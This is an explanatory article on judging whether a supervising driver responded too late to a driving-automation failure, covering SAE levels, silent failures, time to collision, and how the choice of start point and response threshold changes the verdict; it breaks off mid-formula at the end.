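# Judging whether a driver responded too late to an automation failure

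## What a supervising driver is asked to do, and what "in time" could mean

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed while the person in the driver's seat watches the road and corrects the system when it goes wrong. Carmakers usually build it by combining lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which holds a gap to the vehicle ahead. Sometimes the system fails, the driver steps in, and there is a crash or a near miss anyway. Somebody then has to decide whether the driver acted in time. Two people who agree on when everything happened can still reach opposite verdicts, because they mean different things by "too late".

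### Supervising and standing by

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard that divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (all driving, on any road a person could manage). At Levels 2 and 3 the car handles both steering and speed, but a person has to be there to take over.

At Level 2, the driver does all the driving that the system does not. This includes spotting and responding to other vehicles, pedestrians and debris. It also includes supervising, which SAE International defines as monitoring the system's performance, responding to anything inappropriate it does and otherwise completing the driving task. The driver decides when the system should be off and must take over the whole task "immediately" whenever the situation requires it. In the plain-language chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public education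 handout, the duty to supervise appears as "You must constantly supervise these support features".

At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within set conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway, and the person in the driver's seat may look away. When the system is about to leave those conditions, or detects a fault in itself, it issues a takeover request, a signal to resume control, and the driver must respond. The system has to give the driver enough time to respond appropriately, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request.

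SAE International uses the example of a telephone to distinguish monitoring from receptiveness. A person can notice a telephone ringing without having monitored it. Level 2 requires the driver to monitor, while Level 3 requires only receptiveness. But a Level 3 driver must also respond to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a tyre blowing out, even without a request, because the car's lurch serves as the signal. The driver is not expected to notice that the glass has dropped out of a side mirror.

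At Level 2, safety depends on the driver noticing a failure unaided. The system may sound alerts, but the driver is not allowed to wait for one.

Critics doubt that people can do this job. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), a critique of building regulation around the levels, objects in particular to leaving the driver to judge when switching the system off is "appropriate", since so much of what the system is doing is hidden from view. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, a 2021 review by Kotseruba and Tsotsos, stresses that looking at an object does not guarantee noticing it, so even a driver whose eyes are on the hazard may miss it. Despite these objections to the design of the job, the driver still has it. Under the ISO edition of the same standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a driver who neglects to watch the road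 still has the role of driver. But the objections matter to the verdict, because a slow response may be due to carelessness or to a task that careful people also do badly.

### What goes wrong

SAE International uses "system failure" only for malfunctions, and excludes brief lapses by a Level 1 or 2 system that come from the limits of its design. By that definition, a lane-centring system that loses a faded line it was never built to follow has not failed. The driver still has to act, and researchers who study drivers generally use "failure" for both cases, which is more useful when the question is about the driver. Most of the failures a supervising driver has to catch fall into four kinds.

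Automation can fail by missing an obstacle. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers in a simulator and had the automation overlook hazards, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked vehicle while the car goes straight ahead. Similar failures may happen on real roads. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected video and vehicle logs from the trips of 364 drivers and reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers by hand. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those 323, the vehicle visible in the video was missing from the logged signals, late to appear in them or inconsistent with them. The logs cannot show whether a sensor, the tracking software or the carmaker's controller was at fault, so the 97 are only candidates for missed obstacles.

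A car can drift out of its lane when the system follows the wrong line or stops steering through a bend. The cause can also be mechanical. In one example from SAE International's standard, a faulty brake caliper pulls a Level 2 car to the left in stop-and-go traffic until the driver notices and corrects it. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, an earlier simulator experiment by Tyron Louw and colleagues found that drivers occupied with another task responded more slowly to lane-keeping failures and left their lane more.

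Suppose a car on an open motorway brakes hard because its system mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle. The danger now comes from behind, and the useful response is probably to press the accelerator. A method that looks only for braking or steering would record no response from a driver who did this.

In one example, a camera fault stops the system from detecting lane markings, so it turns off and immediately returns steering to the driver. In SAE International's version, a message appears on the centre console at the same moment. In the standard's Level 3 example, by contrast, a radar fails and the system requests help, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds.

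A failure is silent if the system does not announce it to the driver. Missed obstacles and lane drifts are usually silent because a system cannot announce a mistake it has not detected. In the failures that Wang and colleagues simulated, the automation kept controlling the car as if nothing were wrong. Braking for nothing is normally silent too, but the driver feels it at once, so whether a failure is silent is a poor guide to how hard it is to notice. A switch-off is silent unless a chime or message accompanies it. If a message arrives at the same moment as the switch-off, the failure is not silent, but the driver gets no extra time.

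Wang and colleagues think silent failures are probably more common at Level 2 than failures that come with a takeover request, and more dangerous, though they do not count cases. Most experiments have nonetheless studied takeover requests, probably in part because a request gives the experimenter a clear moment from which to time the driver.

### Three quantities measured in seconds

Response time is the interval between a start point the analyst chooses, such as the onset of the failure, and the driver action the analyst counts as the response. Level 3 research uses a specific kind of response time called takeover time, which runs from the takeover request to the start of manual driving.

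The time budget is the time available before harm. At Level 3 the system sets it by deciding how early to ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, rates a takeover as highly urgent if the budget is 8 seconds or less and relaxed if it is 15 seconds or more. In a silent failure the system gives no warning, so traffic and geometry determine the budget, which can be far below 8 seconds.

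Time to collision is the time until impact if speeds and paths stay as they are:

$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

A car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and its system has missed a van 40 metres ahead doing 20 metres per second. The closing speed is 10 metres per second, and dividing the distance by it gives a time to collision of 4 seconds. If the van is standing still, the closing speed is 30 metres per second and the time to collision is 1.3 seconds. The same calculation applies to lane departures. A car 0.6 metres from the lane line and drifting towards it at 0.4 metres per second will cross it in 1.5 seconds. Time to collision is undefined if the car is not closing on anything.

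If speeds are steady, time to collision and time budget are equal at the moment of failure. They differ once someone brakes, because time to collision is a continually updated projection. It can keep falling even after an adequate response. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before.

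Their algebra shows how this can happen. Write $s$ for the gap, $c$ for the closing speed and $b$ for how much harder the following car brakes than the one ahead. Then

$$\frac{d\,(\text{time to collision})}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

and time to collision starts to rise only when $b$ exceeds $c^2/s$. For the moving van that threshold is $10^2/40$, or 2.5 metres per second squared. A driver who brakes at a steady 2 is below it, so time to collision keeps slipping for a little over a second, from 4.0 to about 3.9 seconds, before it recovers. The car nevertheless stops closing with 15 metres to spare. Someone who read the falling figure as proof of a late response would be wrong.

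### Three meanings of "too late"

To label a response, an analyst needs a start point and a cutoff, which is the longest response time that still counts as immediate. A driver's action is anticipatory if it comes before the start point, immediate if it comes between the start point and the cutoff, and late if it comes after the cutoff.

Labels such as "anticipatory" depend heavily on the analyst's choices. In takeovers that involved braking or steering, Wang and Zhou found that 65.6% of drivers had begun to act before the automation disengaged. If the analyst measures from disengagement, those responses count as anticipatory, even though the median lead was only 0.08 seconds and pressing the brake is often what turns the system off.

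The cutoff is where the meanings of "too late" divide.

1. *Slower than a fixed number of seconds.* The analyst adopts one figure for every case, as the one-second guideline does.
2. *Slower than an attentive driver would be.* The analyst finds out how long drivers who were paying attention take in the same situation, and compares.
3. *Too late to avoid the harm.* The analyst works out the last effective moment, the latest time at which a stated action would still avoid the crash, and asks whether the driver beat it.

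A fixed time limit would be easy to apply but is hard to justify. Liang and colleagues found no agreement on a general takeover time. In one large pool of published studies, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. In a set of 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. With a two-second cutoff, the average response would be late in the published studies but in time in the manufacturers' reports. Most of these times are responses to takeover requests, so the figures do not transfer to silent failures, but there is no obvious reason to expect less variation there.

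Comparing a driver with attentive drivers has the advantage of adapting to the situation. In one experiment in the same review, young drivers with no other task averaged 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic. The difficulty is choosing which attentive drivers to compare with. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Giulio Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which drivers braked later after silent failures than when driving by hand. Ordinary supervising drivers will therefore tend to be late by the standard of attentive manual driving, but a standard based on attentive supervising drivers already includes the slowing effect of automation.

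The physical limit depends on speed, distance, brakes and grip, not on what anyone could have noticed. So a very good response can count as too late, and a very poor one as in time. The invented cases below compare a one-second rule with the other two standards. All times are measured from the start of the failure.

| Case | Driver responds at | Attentive drivers respond by | Last effective moment | One-second rule | Attentive-driver standard | Avoiding the harm |
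|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow van, long gap | 1.3 s | 1.6 s | 2.5 s | Late | In time | In time |
| Slow van, long gap | 2.0 s | 1.6 s | 2.5 s | Late | Late | In time |
| Pedestrian steps out | 0.9 s | 1.6 s | 0.7 s | In time | In time | Too late |

The driver in the last row responded faster than attentive drivers usually do and still hit the pedestrian. The driver in the second row was slow by both human standards but had half a second to spare. These results are compatible because how a driver behaved is a separate question from what that behaviour could still change.

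Different people tend to need different verdicts. Experimenters comparing two displays want a measure that treats every participant alike, so a fixed cutoff may do little harm if they also report the response times. System designers care about the slowest drivers. Takeover times cluster at the short end with a long tail of slower ones, so a design that allows for the average driver gives many people too little time, as Liang and colleagues warn. Regulators need to know whether, across a whole fleet, a system that relies on supervision leaves enough time for the people who buy it.

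Crash investigators usually have to establish whether earlier action would have prevented the crash, so they need to identify the last moment when action could have worked. Courts may need to do that too, but they also have to ask what they could fairly expect of the driver, and for that question the comparison with attentive drivers matters more. The level of automation will not settle that question. SAE International describes its levels as "technical rather than legal", and it gives no number of seconds for "immediately" in its list of the Level 2 driver's duties.

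## Choosing when the clock starts

A driver's response time depends on when the clock starts, and a single failure has several possible starting points. They usually occur in this order: a fault inside the system, the first change in the car's behaviour, the first cue a driver could see, the start of the conflict, a warning, and the system's disengagement. Some failures skip one of these events or reverse the order of two. A silent failure has no warning, for instance, and the driver's own action often causes the disengagement.

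### One drift, timed four ways

In an invented run, a car's lane centring stops following the lane, and the car starts to drift at 0 seconds. The drift becomes visible from the driver's seat at 0.6 seconds. The driver steers at 1.4 seconds, which turns the system off at 1.5 seconds. Without that steering, the car would have crossed the lane line at 2.4 seconds. The analyst uses a one-second cutoff.

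| Start point | Moment | Response time | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault and start of drift | 0 s | 1.4 s | Late |
| First visible cue | 0.6 s | 0.8 s | Immediate |
| Disengagement | 1.5 s | −0.1 s | Anticipatory |
| Projected line crossing | 2.4 s | −1.0 s | Anticipatory |

The driver did the same thing in every row. The 1.4 seconds measures how long the car went uncorrected, which matters to an engineer studying how far a fault can carry the car. The 0.8 seconds comes closer to measuring how quickly the driver used the available information. The minus 1.0 measures how much room was left, so a slow driver in a wide lane could get the same score.

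### The fault inside the system

Starting the clock at the fault is appealing because the trouble begins there and the fault's timing doesn't depend on the driver. In a simulator, the experimenter also knows when the fault occurs, having caused it. But even then, the moment can be hard to define. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 drivers supervise a car whose automation followed a pre-recorded path into a motorcyclist, as if it had failed to detect the motorcycle. The path was wrong before the trial began, but drivers could hardly have seen anything wrong until the car came near the motorcyclist.

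On the road, it is much harder to tell when a fault began. Wang and colleagues note that silent failures can arise in perception, decision-making or control. A control fault may change the car's motion almost at once, whereas a failure to detect a van may have no effect for several seconds. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* points out that the same failure can impair both the system's driving and its ability to monitor that driving, so the car may not have logged the fault.

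Outsiders have the further problem that carmakers keep their perception software private. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied production lane-keeping systems and could record the lane-detection status on the dashboard, but not what the system perceived. They also had no second-by-second ground truth to check it against. The readability of a lane marking varies continuously with wear, contrast, light, weather and the camera, so when a painted line fades over two hundred metres, there may be no instant at which the fault started.

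If the clock starts at the fault, the measured response time includes time when the driver had nothing to notice, even if the fault is dated exactly. In the invented run, this is 0.6 of the 1.4 seconds, and without it the response would not be judged late.

### The first change in the car's behaviour

An investigator with no access to the software can still estimate when a car left its normal course from logs of lane position, steering and acceleration. Cars wander a little within the lane even in normal driving, so the investigator has to decide how much movement counts as the start of a drift. A low threshold will pick up ordinary wander, and a high one will start the clock when the drift is well under way.

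This start point suits drifts and phantom braking. It works badly for missed obstacles, because the car just carries on as before. The analyst then has to estimate when the car should have acted.

One option is to start the clock when the driver passes a fixed point on the road. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, a pair of studies of repeated use, timed reactions from a "reaction reference line". In the failure event of the second study, 15 participants, about 65%, intervened only after passing a speed limit sign. Four of them came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and one crashed. A fixed line gives every driver the same starting point, but the comparison of smallest times to collision excluded drivers who intervened before the line.

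Participants who had already encountered the system's limits reacted sooner than those who had not. The line itself cannot show that difference in expectation.

### The first cue a driver could see

When judging a driver, the best point to start the clock is the first visible cue, because nobody can respond to what they cannot perceive. Flight testers use a similar idea, the "recognition point" at which a pilot would be expected to notice the need to act, and NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, has estimated after crashes when hazards became visible. The first cue is not always visual, though, since a driver feels phantom braking or a sudden lurch through the seat before seeing much sign of it.

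Drivers may also see a road user before they can tell that it is a hazard. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compared pedestrians who became a hazard with pedestrians who did not. Drivers typically first looked at the pedestrian on the left before that pedestrian reached the edge of the road. Until then, the hazardous and harmless versions looked identical, including the walking speed. Starting the clock at the first glance would therefore count time before the hazard existed.

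*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) takes up a proposal by Engström and colleagues to start the clock at the first surprising evidence of an event that requires a response. When a driver expects the car ahead to brake, as at a red light, its brake lights are a poor place to start. The same lights on an otherwise empty motorway are surprising, so the clock can start when they come on. The driver then accumulates evidence until it is strong enough to act on, which may take a fraction of a second if the car ahead brakes hard and much longer if it slows gently.

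Supervised automation complicates this because the driver is often surprised by their own car. A supervising driver who sees a slow van expects the car to brake, so the surprising evidence is the lack of braking. When the car should have braked depends on how late the system normally brakes, and two drivers with different experience of the same model could reasonably disagree. The surprise models in that work deal with events outside the car, such as another road user's behaviour, so applying them here is an extension that still needs testing.

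According to *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026), drivers in head-on emergencies see the threat, wait and then respond, in a pattern that depends on the time left, on uncertainty and on what the surroundings allow them to do. Waiting can be sensible, since an oncoming car that strays over the centre line may well go back. A driver supervising automation may similarly give a drifting car a moment to correct itself. If the clock starts at the first cue, that pause looks the same as inattention. To tell them apart, an investigator needs other evidence, such as eye-tracking or a video of the driver's hands moving to the wheel.

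### How analysts fix the visible cue

Most analysts work from video. A coder steps through the recording and marks the first frame in which the trouble shows, so the frame rate limits precision. *An Open Case-based Reasoning Framework for Personalized On-board Driving Assistance* (2022) calculated its times from video at 7.5 frames per second, dividing the difference between the starting and ending frame numbers by the frame rate. Frames at that rate are 0.13 seconds apart, a noticeable part of a one-second cutoff. Its intervals ran from the start of the precipitating event, which set off the conflict, to the end of the last evasive manoeuvre. Most of these intervals lasted between 1 and 9 seconds. They are much longer than response times because they include the manoeuvre.

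The coder's judgement about how much drift a driver could notice affects the response time more than the video's frame rate does. Suppose the car in the invented run starts 60 centimetres from the lane line and drifts at a steady 25 centimetres per second, reaching the line at 2.4 seconds. At 0.6 seconds it has moved 15 centimetres. Two coders could read the video correctly and still start the clock at different times. One who thinks a driver could notice 5 centimetres of drift would start it at 0.2 seconds, making the response time 1.2 seconds and the driver late. One who requires 25 centimetres would start it at 1.0 seconds and get a response time of 0.4 seconds.

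It is good practice for two people to code the start point separately and discuss any large disagreement. The difference they can leave unresolved needs to be small compared with the margin by which the response counts as late or on time. If they discuss only gaps of 0.3 seconds or more, they could follow the protocol and still leave one start point at 0.35 seconds and the other at 0.6. The response time would then be 1.05 seconds or 0.8, and the label would depend on which start point was used.

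Experimenters can also show the recording to pilot viewers, who take no part in the experiment, and have them press a button when they notice something wrong. The median press time becomes the start point. This is better than relying on one coder's opinion, and the spread of the press times shows how ambiguous the cue was. However, viewers usually know that something will go wrong, so they may notice it sooner than a driver an hour into a dull journey, which would start the clock too early. Each press also includes the viewer's own reaction time, and unless the analyst subtracts it, every driver's measured response time will be a few tenths of a second too short.

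For a vehicle ahead, some analysts use looming, the rate at which the vehicle grows in the driver's view. (Models of braking use looming too, for a different purpose.) For a vehicle of width $w$ at distance $s$, with closing speed $c$, the rate at which its visual angle grows is approximately

$$\text{looming} \approx \frac{w\,c}{s^2}$$

The van in the earlier example is 40 metres ahead, with a closing speed of 10 metres per second. If it is 2 metres wide, looming begins at 0.0125 radians per second. With a threshold of 0.02, the clock starts 0.8 seconds after the failure, when the gap has shrunk to about 32 metres. With a threshold of 0.05, it starts after 2 seconds, at 20 metres. A driver who brakes 1.5 seconds after the failure therefore responds 0.7 seconds after the clock starts under the lower threshold, but half a second before it starts under the higher one. With the higher threshold,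 the analyst also has to project when the looming would have reached 0.05 without braking, because the braking may have prevented it.

The main merit of a threshold is that it makes coding repeatable, but choosing its value still requires judgement.

Published agreement figures may not measure agreement on timing. Wang and Zhou had members of their team relabel 325 clips without seeing the original labels, and the two sets matched for 79.4%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53. The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement. These labels described the kind of situation, such as whether the driver was turning or following the lane, not when anything happened. Given that trained reviewers disagreed about the situation in one clip in five, it would be optimistic to assume they would agree to within a tenth of a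 second on when it began.

### The start of the conflict

A conflict starts when a crash or a lane departure becomes the expected result unless somebody acts. Analysts can define the start as a line crossing, the moment time to collision falls below a chosen value, or a precipitating event such as another car cutting in. Because this start point is tied to the danger, analysts can use it to fairly compare two runs in which the danger developed at different speeds.

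Starting the clock at the conflict makes it hard to score good drivers who respond before it. In the invented run, the driver prevented the line crossing, so the response time of minus 1.0 seconds assumes that the drift would have continued at the same speed. In the hazard perception study, most drivers were proactive when driving by hand, but with Level 2 automation they made their first relevant manoeuvre later, with a shorter time to collision. An analyst who started the clock at the conflict and averaged only the positive response times would discard many of the proactive drivers. Responses in manual driving would then look slower than they were, and the gap between the two conditions would shrink.

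### A warning

A warning is a popular start point largely because the log records its exact time. For a Level 3 driver, who is allowed to look away, the takeover request is the natural start point. Liang and colleagues found that different studies use different names for the same interval, and *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* uses "takeover time" for the period from the driver taking over to the collision, so anyone borrowing a figure needs to check what it measures.

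The warning is a poor starting point for timing a supervising driver's response because the driver has a duty to act even without one. It can also come very late. In the same real-vehicle tests, two cars issued takeover requests an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane.

*Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times* analysed records from companies testing autonomous cars in California. The state's rule timed the test driver from the alert until they resumed manual control, which left out the time needed to perceive the problem beforehand. After system failures, the mean time was 0.83 seconds across 165 cases at Google and 0.84 seconds across 487 at Mercedes-Benz. Under a one-second cutoff, a driver who matched those averages in either of the two cars would count as having responded immediately, even though the car would already have been out of its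 lane for about a quarter of a second or more.

Often there is no warning to start the clock from. Yang and colleagues examined 39,800 seconds of ordinary driving in 13 vehicle models from three manufacturers. They compared the dashboard status with the driver's steering and with the confidence of a separate vision system processing images of the same road. Since any of the three could be wrong, they used a statistical model that infers how often each one is right from the pattern of agreement. They estimated that the dashboard showed the lane as undetected in only 47% of the seconds when the markings were hard to perceive. In half of the sustained episodes of low confidence, it never did.

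The 47% figure depends on the three signals making errors independently, which might not hold if, say, the same glare affects both cameras. But Yang and colleagues also found that after silent seconds when the driver was not in control, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when the dashboard and the separate system agreed. Starting the clock at the dashboard message would therefore leave out many of the cases in which a driver most needed to act.

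### Disengagement, and what ADAS-TO shows

Disengagement is the easiest moment to find in a vehicle log, but the driver often causes it, which makes it a poor starting point for timing the driver's response. George and colleagues gave their drivers two kinds of control. With traded control, a steering torque above 0.2 newton metres cut the automation's authority to zero, so the driver's response caused the disengagement. With haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both applied torque to the wheel, and the automation did not hand over at all. Timing from disengagement would give a response time of roughly zero with traded control and no response time with haptic shared control.

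The best evidence that this also happens on real roads comes from ADAS-TO, Wang and Zhou's collection of 16,446 clips from 364 drivers, 2,585 drives and 99 vehicle models. The cars were fitted with openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that either drove the car or only logged what the factory system did. Factory systems account for about two-thirds of the clips. Each 20-second clip has the logged disengagement in the middle and combines road video with the driver's inputs, the state of the automation and the car's motion.

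Many of these takeovers have nothing to do with a failure, because a driver also ends the automation by braking for a red light or turning off the road. Wang and Zhou therefore excluded turns, lane changes, stops for traffic controls and unclear cases, which left 6,206 manually reviewed events in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In some of these, the driver simply disliked how the car was handling the traffic.

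In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the logged disengagement, so the response time measured from disengagement is negative. This makes disengagement a poor start point, because a distracted driver who brakes at the last moment gets much the same small negative number as an alert one who brakes early. The median lead was 0.08 seconds, but it partly reflects how each car processes a brake press and when its signals reach the log, so the size of the lead is a poor measure of the driver's speed.

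A logged disengagement does not show whether the driver or the system ended the automation. Wang and Zhou looked separately at 308 disengagements that came within three seconds of the car starting to close on a vehicle ahead. Braking led to 209 of them, but 12 had no recorded driver input from ten seconds before to two seconds after. Some disengagements may come from a cancel button, and others from the system.

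Danger often kept growing after disengagement, as it did in most of the 2,031 events, described earlier, in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead. Over a wider set of takeovers with a vehicle ahead, the median minimum time to collision fell from 12.8 to 8.7 seconds. In events that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

Wang and Zhou warn against reading that 1.2 seconds as a reaction time, since most of these drivers were already acting. The delay includes the time it takes for braking to build up and for the difference in speed to shrink, so applying a one-second reaction cutoff to it would make the average driver look late. The narrowing does show that the transfer of control falls in the middle of the event, in many cases before the closest approach. An assessment therefore has to cover the time before disengagement,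 when the danger arose, and the time after it, when the danger was often greatest.

Wang and Zhou estimate that conflicts took longer still to end, with a median of 2.1 seconds until the car stopped closing on the vehicle ahead or time to collision returned to its earlier level. About three-quarters of conflicts were over within five seconds. The estimate is shaky because in 772 of the 2,031 events the vehicle ahead dropped out of the log before the conflict had ended. Wang and Zhou built every clip around a disengagement, so the collection leaves out drivers who did nothing while the automation stayed on and cannot show how often that happens.

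The recordings suggest a better start point for missed obstacles. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then ran it over one-second stretches of the approach before each takeover. Takeover was more likely when the real car was closing faster, relative to the gap, than the simulated driver would have allowed. Each additional 0.01 per second of this excess raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 20%. An analyst could start the clock when the excess first appears, which would date a failure even when the car's behaviour had not changed. The idea needs more work before anyone relies on it in a verdict, because the excess improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly. Wang and Zhou also do not claim to have measured what any particular driver expected the car to do.

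## Choosing which action counts as the response

Measuring response time also requires an end point. A driver who notices a failure may look up, sit forward, take hold of the wheel, move a foot towards the brake, begin to steer and finally steer hard enough to change the car's path. An analyst could treat any of these actions as the response, and they can be several seconds apart.

### From noticing to acting

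When a driver has looked away from the road, the response starts with an eye movement. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, gave 32 drivers a visually demanding task in a simulator while the car drove itself, then issued a takeover request. A head-mounted eye tracker recorded the first eye movement away from the task and, separately, the first look at the road scene. The two can differ because a driver who looks up may look at something other than the road. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, found that drivers often looked at the instrument cluster after a request and, for up to 15 seconds, watched the road ahead less than manual drivers did. Without an eye tracker, a coder can classify glances from a video of the driver's face.

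The moment when a driver realises that something is wrong is harder to record because it is a mental event. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, marked the first frame of test-track video in which the driver appeared to recognise an unexpected event, based on signs such as a change of expression or a stretch of the neck to see further down the road. This "surprise reaction" is probably the least reliable step in the response sequence. One person coded all the videos, which also showed whether the driver crashed, so hindsight may have influenced the coding.

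Hand contact takes less judgement to identify. Gold and colleagues' simulator detected hands on the wheel, while Pipkorn and colleagues used the first video frame in which any part of a hand touched it. Some production cars sense only torque on the wheel and can miss a hand resting on it lightly, which is a problem when crash investigators rely on the car's hands-on record.

The log records when the brake pedal moves but not when the driver's foot starts moving towards it, so the analyst needs a camera in the footwell. Without one, a driver whose foot is already hovering over the brake will seem less prepared than they are. Pipkorn and colleagues' cameras covered the road and the driver's face and upper body, and their sequence of driver responses does not include the foot moving to the brake.

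Analysts usually identify the first steering or braking input from the car's own signals. Pipkorn and colleagues identified braking from an on/off signal for the pedal. For steering, they judged the first frame of the manoeuvre from video, with the help of an on/off signal for torque on the wheel. Torque is useful at Level 2 because the lane-centring system also turns the wheel, so a change in wheel angle does not prove that the driver steered. The last step is an input large enough to change the car's path, which the analyst needs a threshold to identify.

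In Pipkorn's experiments, drivers differed in the order and timing of looking, taking the wheel, switching off the automation and moving their feet. A supervising driver may also have finished several of these steps before anything goes wrong, since their eyes should already be on the road and their hands may already be on the wheel. Pipkorn's earlier thesis, *The automation effect* (2020), separates a preparation phase, which includes putting the hands on the wheel, from the phase in which the driver intervenes and steadies the car. This distinction helps in judging lateness because preparation does not change the car's course.

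### Two readings of takeover time

Takeover time usually means the time from the takeover request to the start of manual driving, a definition from ISO 21959, an international standard on human performance in automated driving. Liang and colleagues explain that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some measure until motor readiness, the first visible sign that the driver is physically re-engaging with the controls, such as a hand on the wheel or a press of the button that switches to manual driving. Others measure until the driver starts to control the car deliberately, with a meaningful steering or pedal input.

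*DeepTake* (2020), a system for predicting takeovers, measured takeover time up to the moment the driver pressed two buttons on the steering wheel at once. It classed times under 2.6 seconds as low and times over 6.1 seconds as high. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, which recorded 540 takeovers, drivers pressed the button after 3.12 seconds on average but needed another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. By the *DeepTake* classes, the average takeover time is medium if measured to the button press and high, at 7.01 seconds, if measured to control. Adding a constant would not convert one measure into the other, because the interval between button press and control ranged from 0.05 to 21.2 seconds.

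Liang and colleagues adopt the second interpretation and exclude studies that define takeover time differently. They do so partly because the time drivers take to reach motor readiness changes little between takeover scenarios, possibly because putting the hands back on the wheel is largely a reflex. They also want to understand drivers' decisions, which a deliberate input reflects. The first reason matters more when judging lateness, because a measure that barely differs between easy and hard situations is little help in judging how a driver coped with a particular one. Motor readiness is still worth measuring if the question is whether an alert gets people's hands back on the wheel.

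Inconsistent terminology also makes the choice harder. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* states that the takeover process has no clear beginning or end. It describes a scheme, which it credits to Gold, in which the takeover begins when the driver's hands and feet return to the controls and ends when the driver brakes or turns the wheel. Returning the hands to the wheel therefore ends the takeover time in some studies and starts the takeover in others.

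For a silent failure, an analyst can borrow only the end point of the ISO definition, and has to say which interpretation of it.

### How large an input has to be

The most common thresholds are a steering-wheel angle of 2 degrees or a brake pedal position of 10%, whichever the driver reaches first. Gold and colleagues proposed them in 2013 after looking at their own participants' driving. They reasoned that below those limits, drivers steer only to stabilise the car, and pressing the brake produces no evident deceleration. Liang and colleagues treat reaching either threshold as the usual sign of a first conscious input.

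Other studies use different thresholds. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of takeover readiness, counts pressing the brake or accelerator beyond 1% or turning the wheel more than 1 degree as a response. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* uses 5% of brake pedal travel or a steering torque of more than 2 newton metres. In George and colleagues' simulator, a tenth of that torque ended the automation's control, so a driver could have taken over by steering without meeting the 2 newton metre threshold.

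A larger threshold always gives a later response time, unless the driver moves the control instantly. If the driver starts to turn the wheel at time $t_0$ and turns it at a steady rate $r$, the wheel passes a threshold $\theta$ at

$$t = t_0 + \frac{\theta}{r}$$

In the previous section's invented example, the lane drift becomes visible at 0.6 seconds and the driver begins to correct it at 1.4 seconds. Suppose the driver's hand reaches the wheel at 1.0 seconds and the wheel then turns at 6 degrees per second. Response time is measured from the first visible cue, and the cutoff is one second.

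| Action that stops the clock | Moment | Response time | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand touches the wheel | 1.0 s | 0.4 s | Immediate |
| Wheel starts to turn | 1.4 s | 0.8 s | Immediate |
| Wheel passes 1 degree | 1.57 s | 0.97 s | Immediate |
| Wheel passes 2 degrees | 1.73 s | 1.13 s | Late |

The time a threshold adds depends on how fast the driver turns the wheel or presses the pedal, so the choice of threshold can change which driver looks faster. Suppose one driver starts to steer 0.7 seconds after the cue, at 4 degrees per second, and another starts after 1.0 seconds, at 20 degrees per second. The gentle driver passes 1 degree first, at 0.95 seconds against 1.05, but the abrupt driver passes 2 degrees first, at 1.1 seconds against 1.2. A 2-degree threshold therefore makes the driver who noticed sooner look slower. Similarly, a driver who eases the brake pedal down at 25% of its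 travel per second reaches 1% after 0.04 seconds and 10% after 0.4, while for a driver who presses it hard, either threshold may add only a few hundredths of a second.

A very small threshold may count control inputs that are not responses to the failure. *When Context Dominates* justifies its 1% limits as enough to separate driver actions from sensor noise when the controls are in neutral, but an action can pass those limits without being an attempt to avoid something. A supervising driver may also touch the controls for reasons unrelated to the road. In Pipkorn and colleagues' experiments, drivers in the hands-on group who let go of the wheel for more than five seconds saw a message ending "Apply steering". A nudge of the wheel in response to that message could pass a low torque threshold just as a failure begins.

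If the log records the whole movement, the analyst can use the threshold to identify a clearly deliberate input, then work backwards and report the start of that movement as the onset. In the table above, this would give 0.8 seconds under either angle threshold.

A fixed angle also has a different effect at different speeds. Ignoring tyre slip, the sideways acceleration from turning the steering wheel by an angle $\theta$, in radians, is roughly

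$$a \approx \frac{v^2\,\theta}{n\,L}$$

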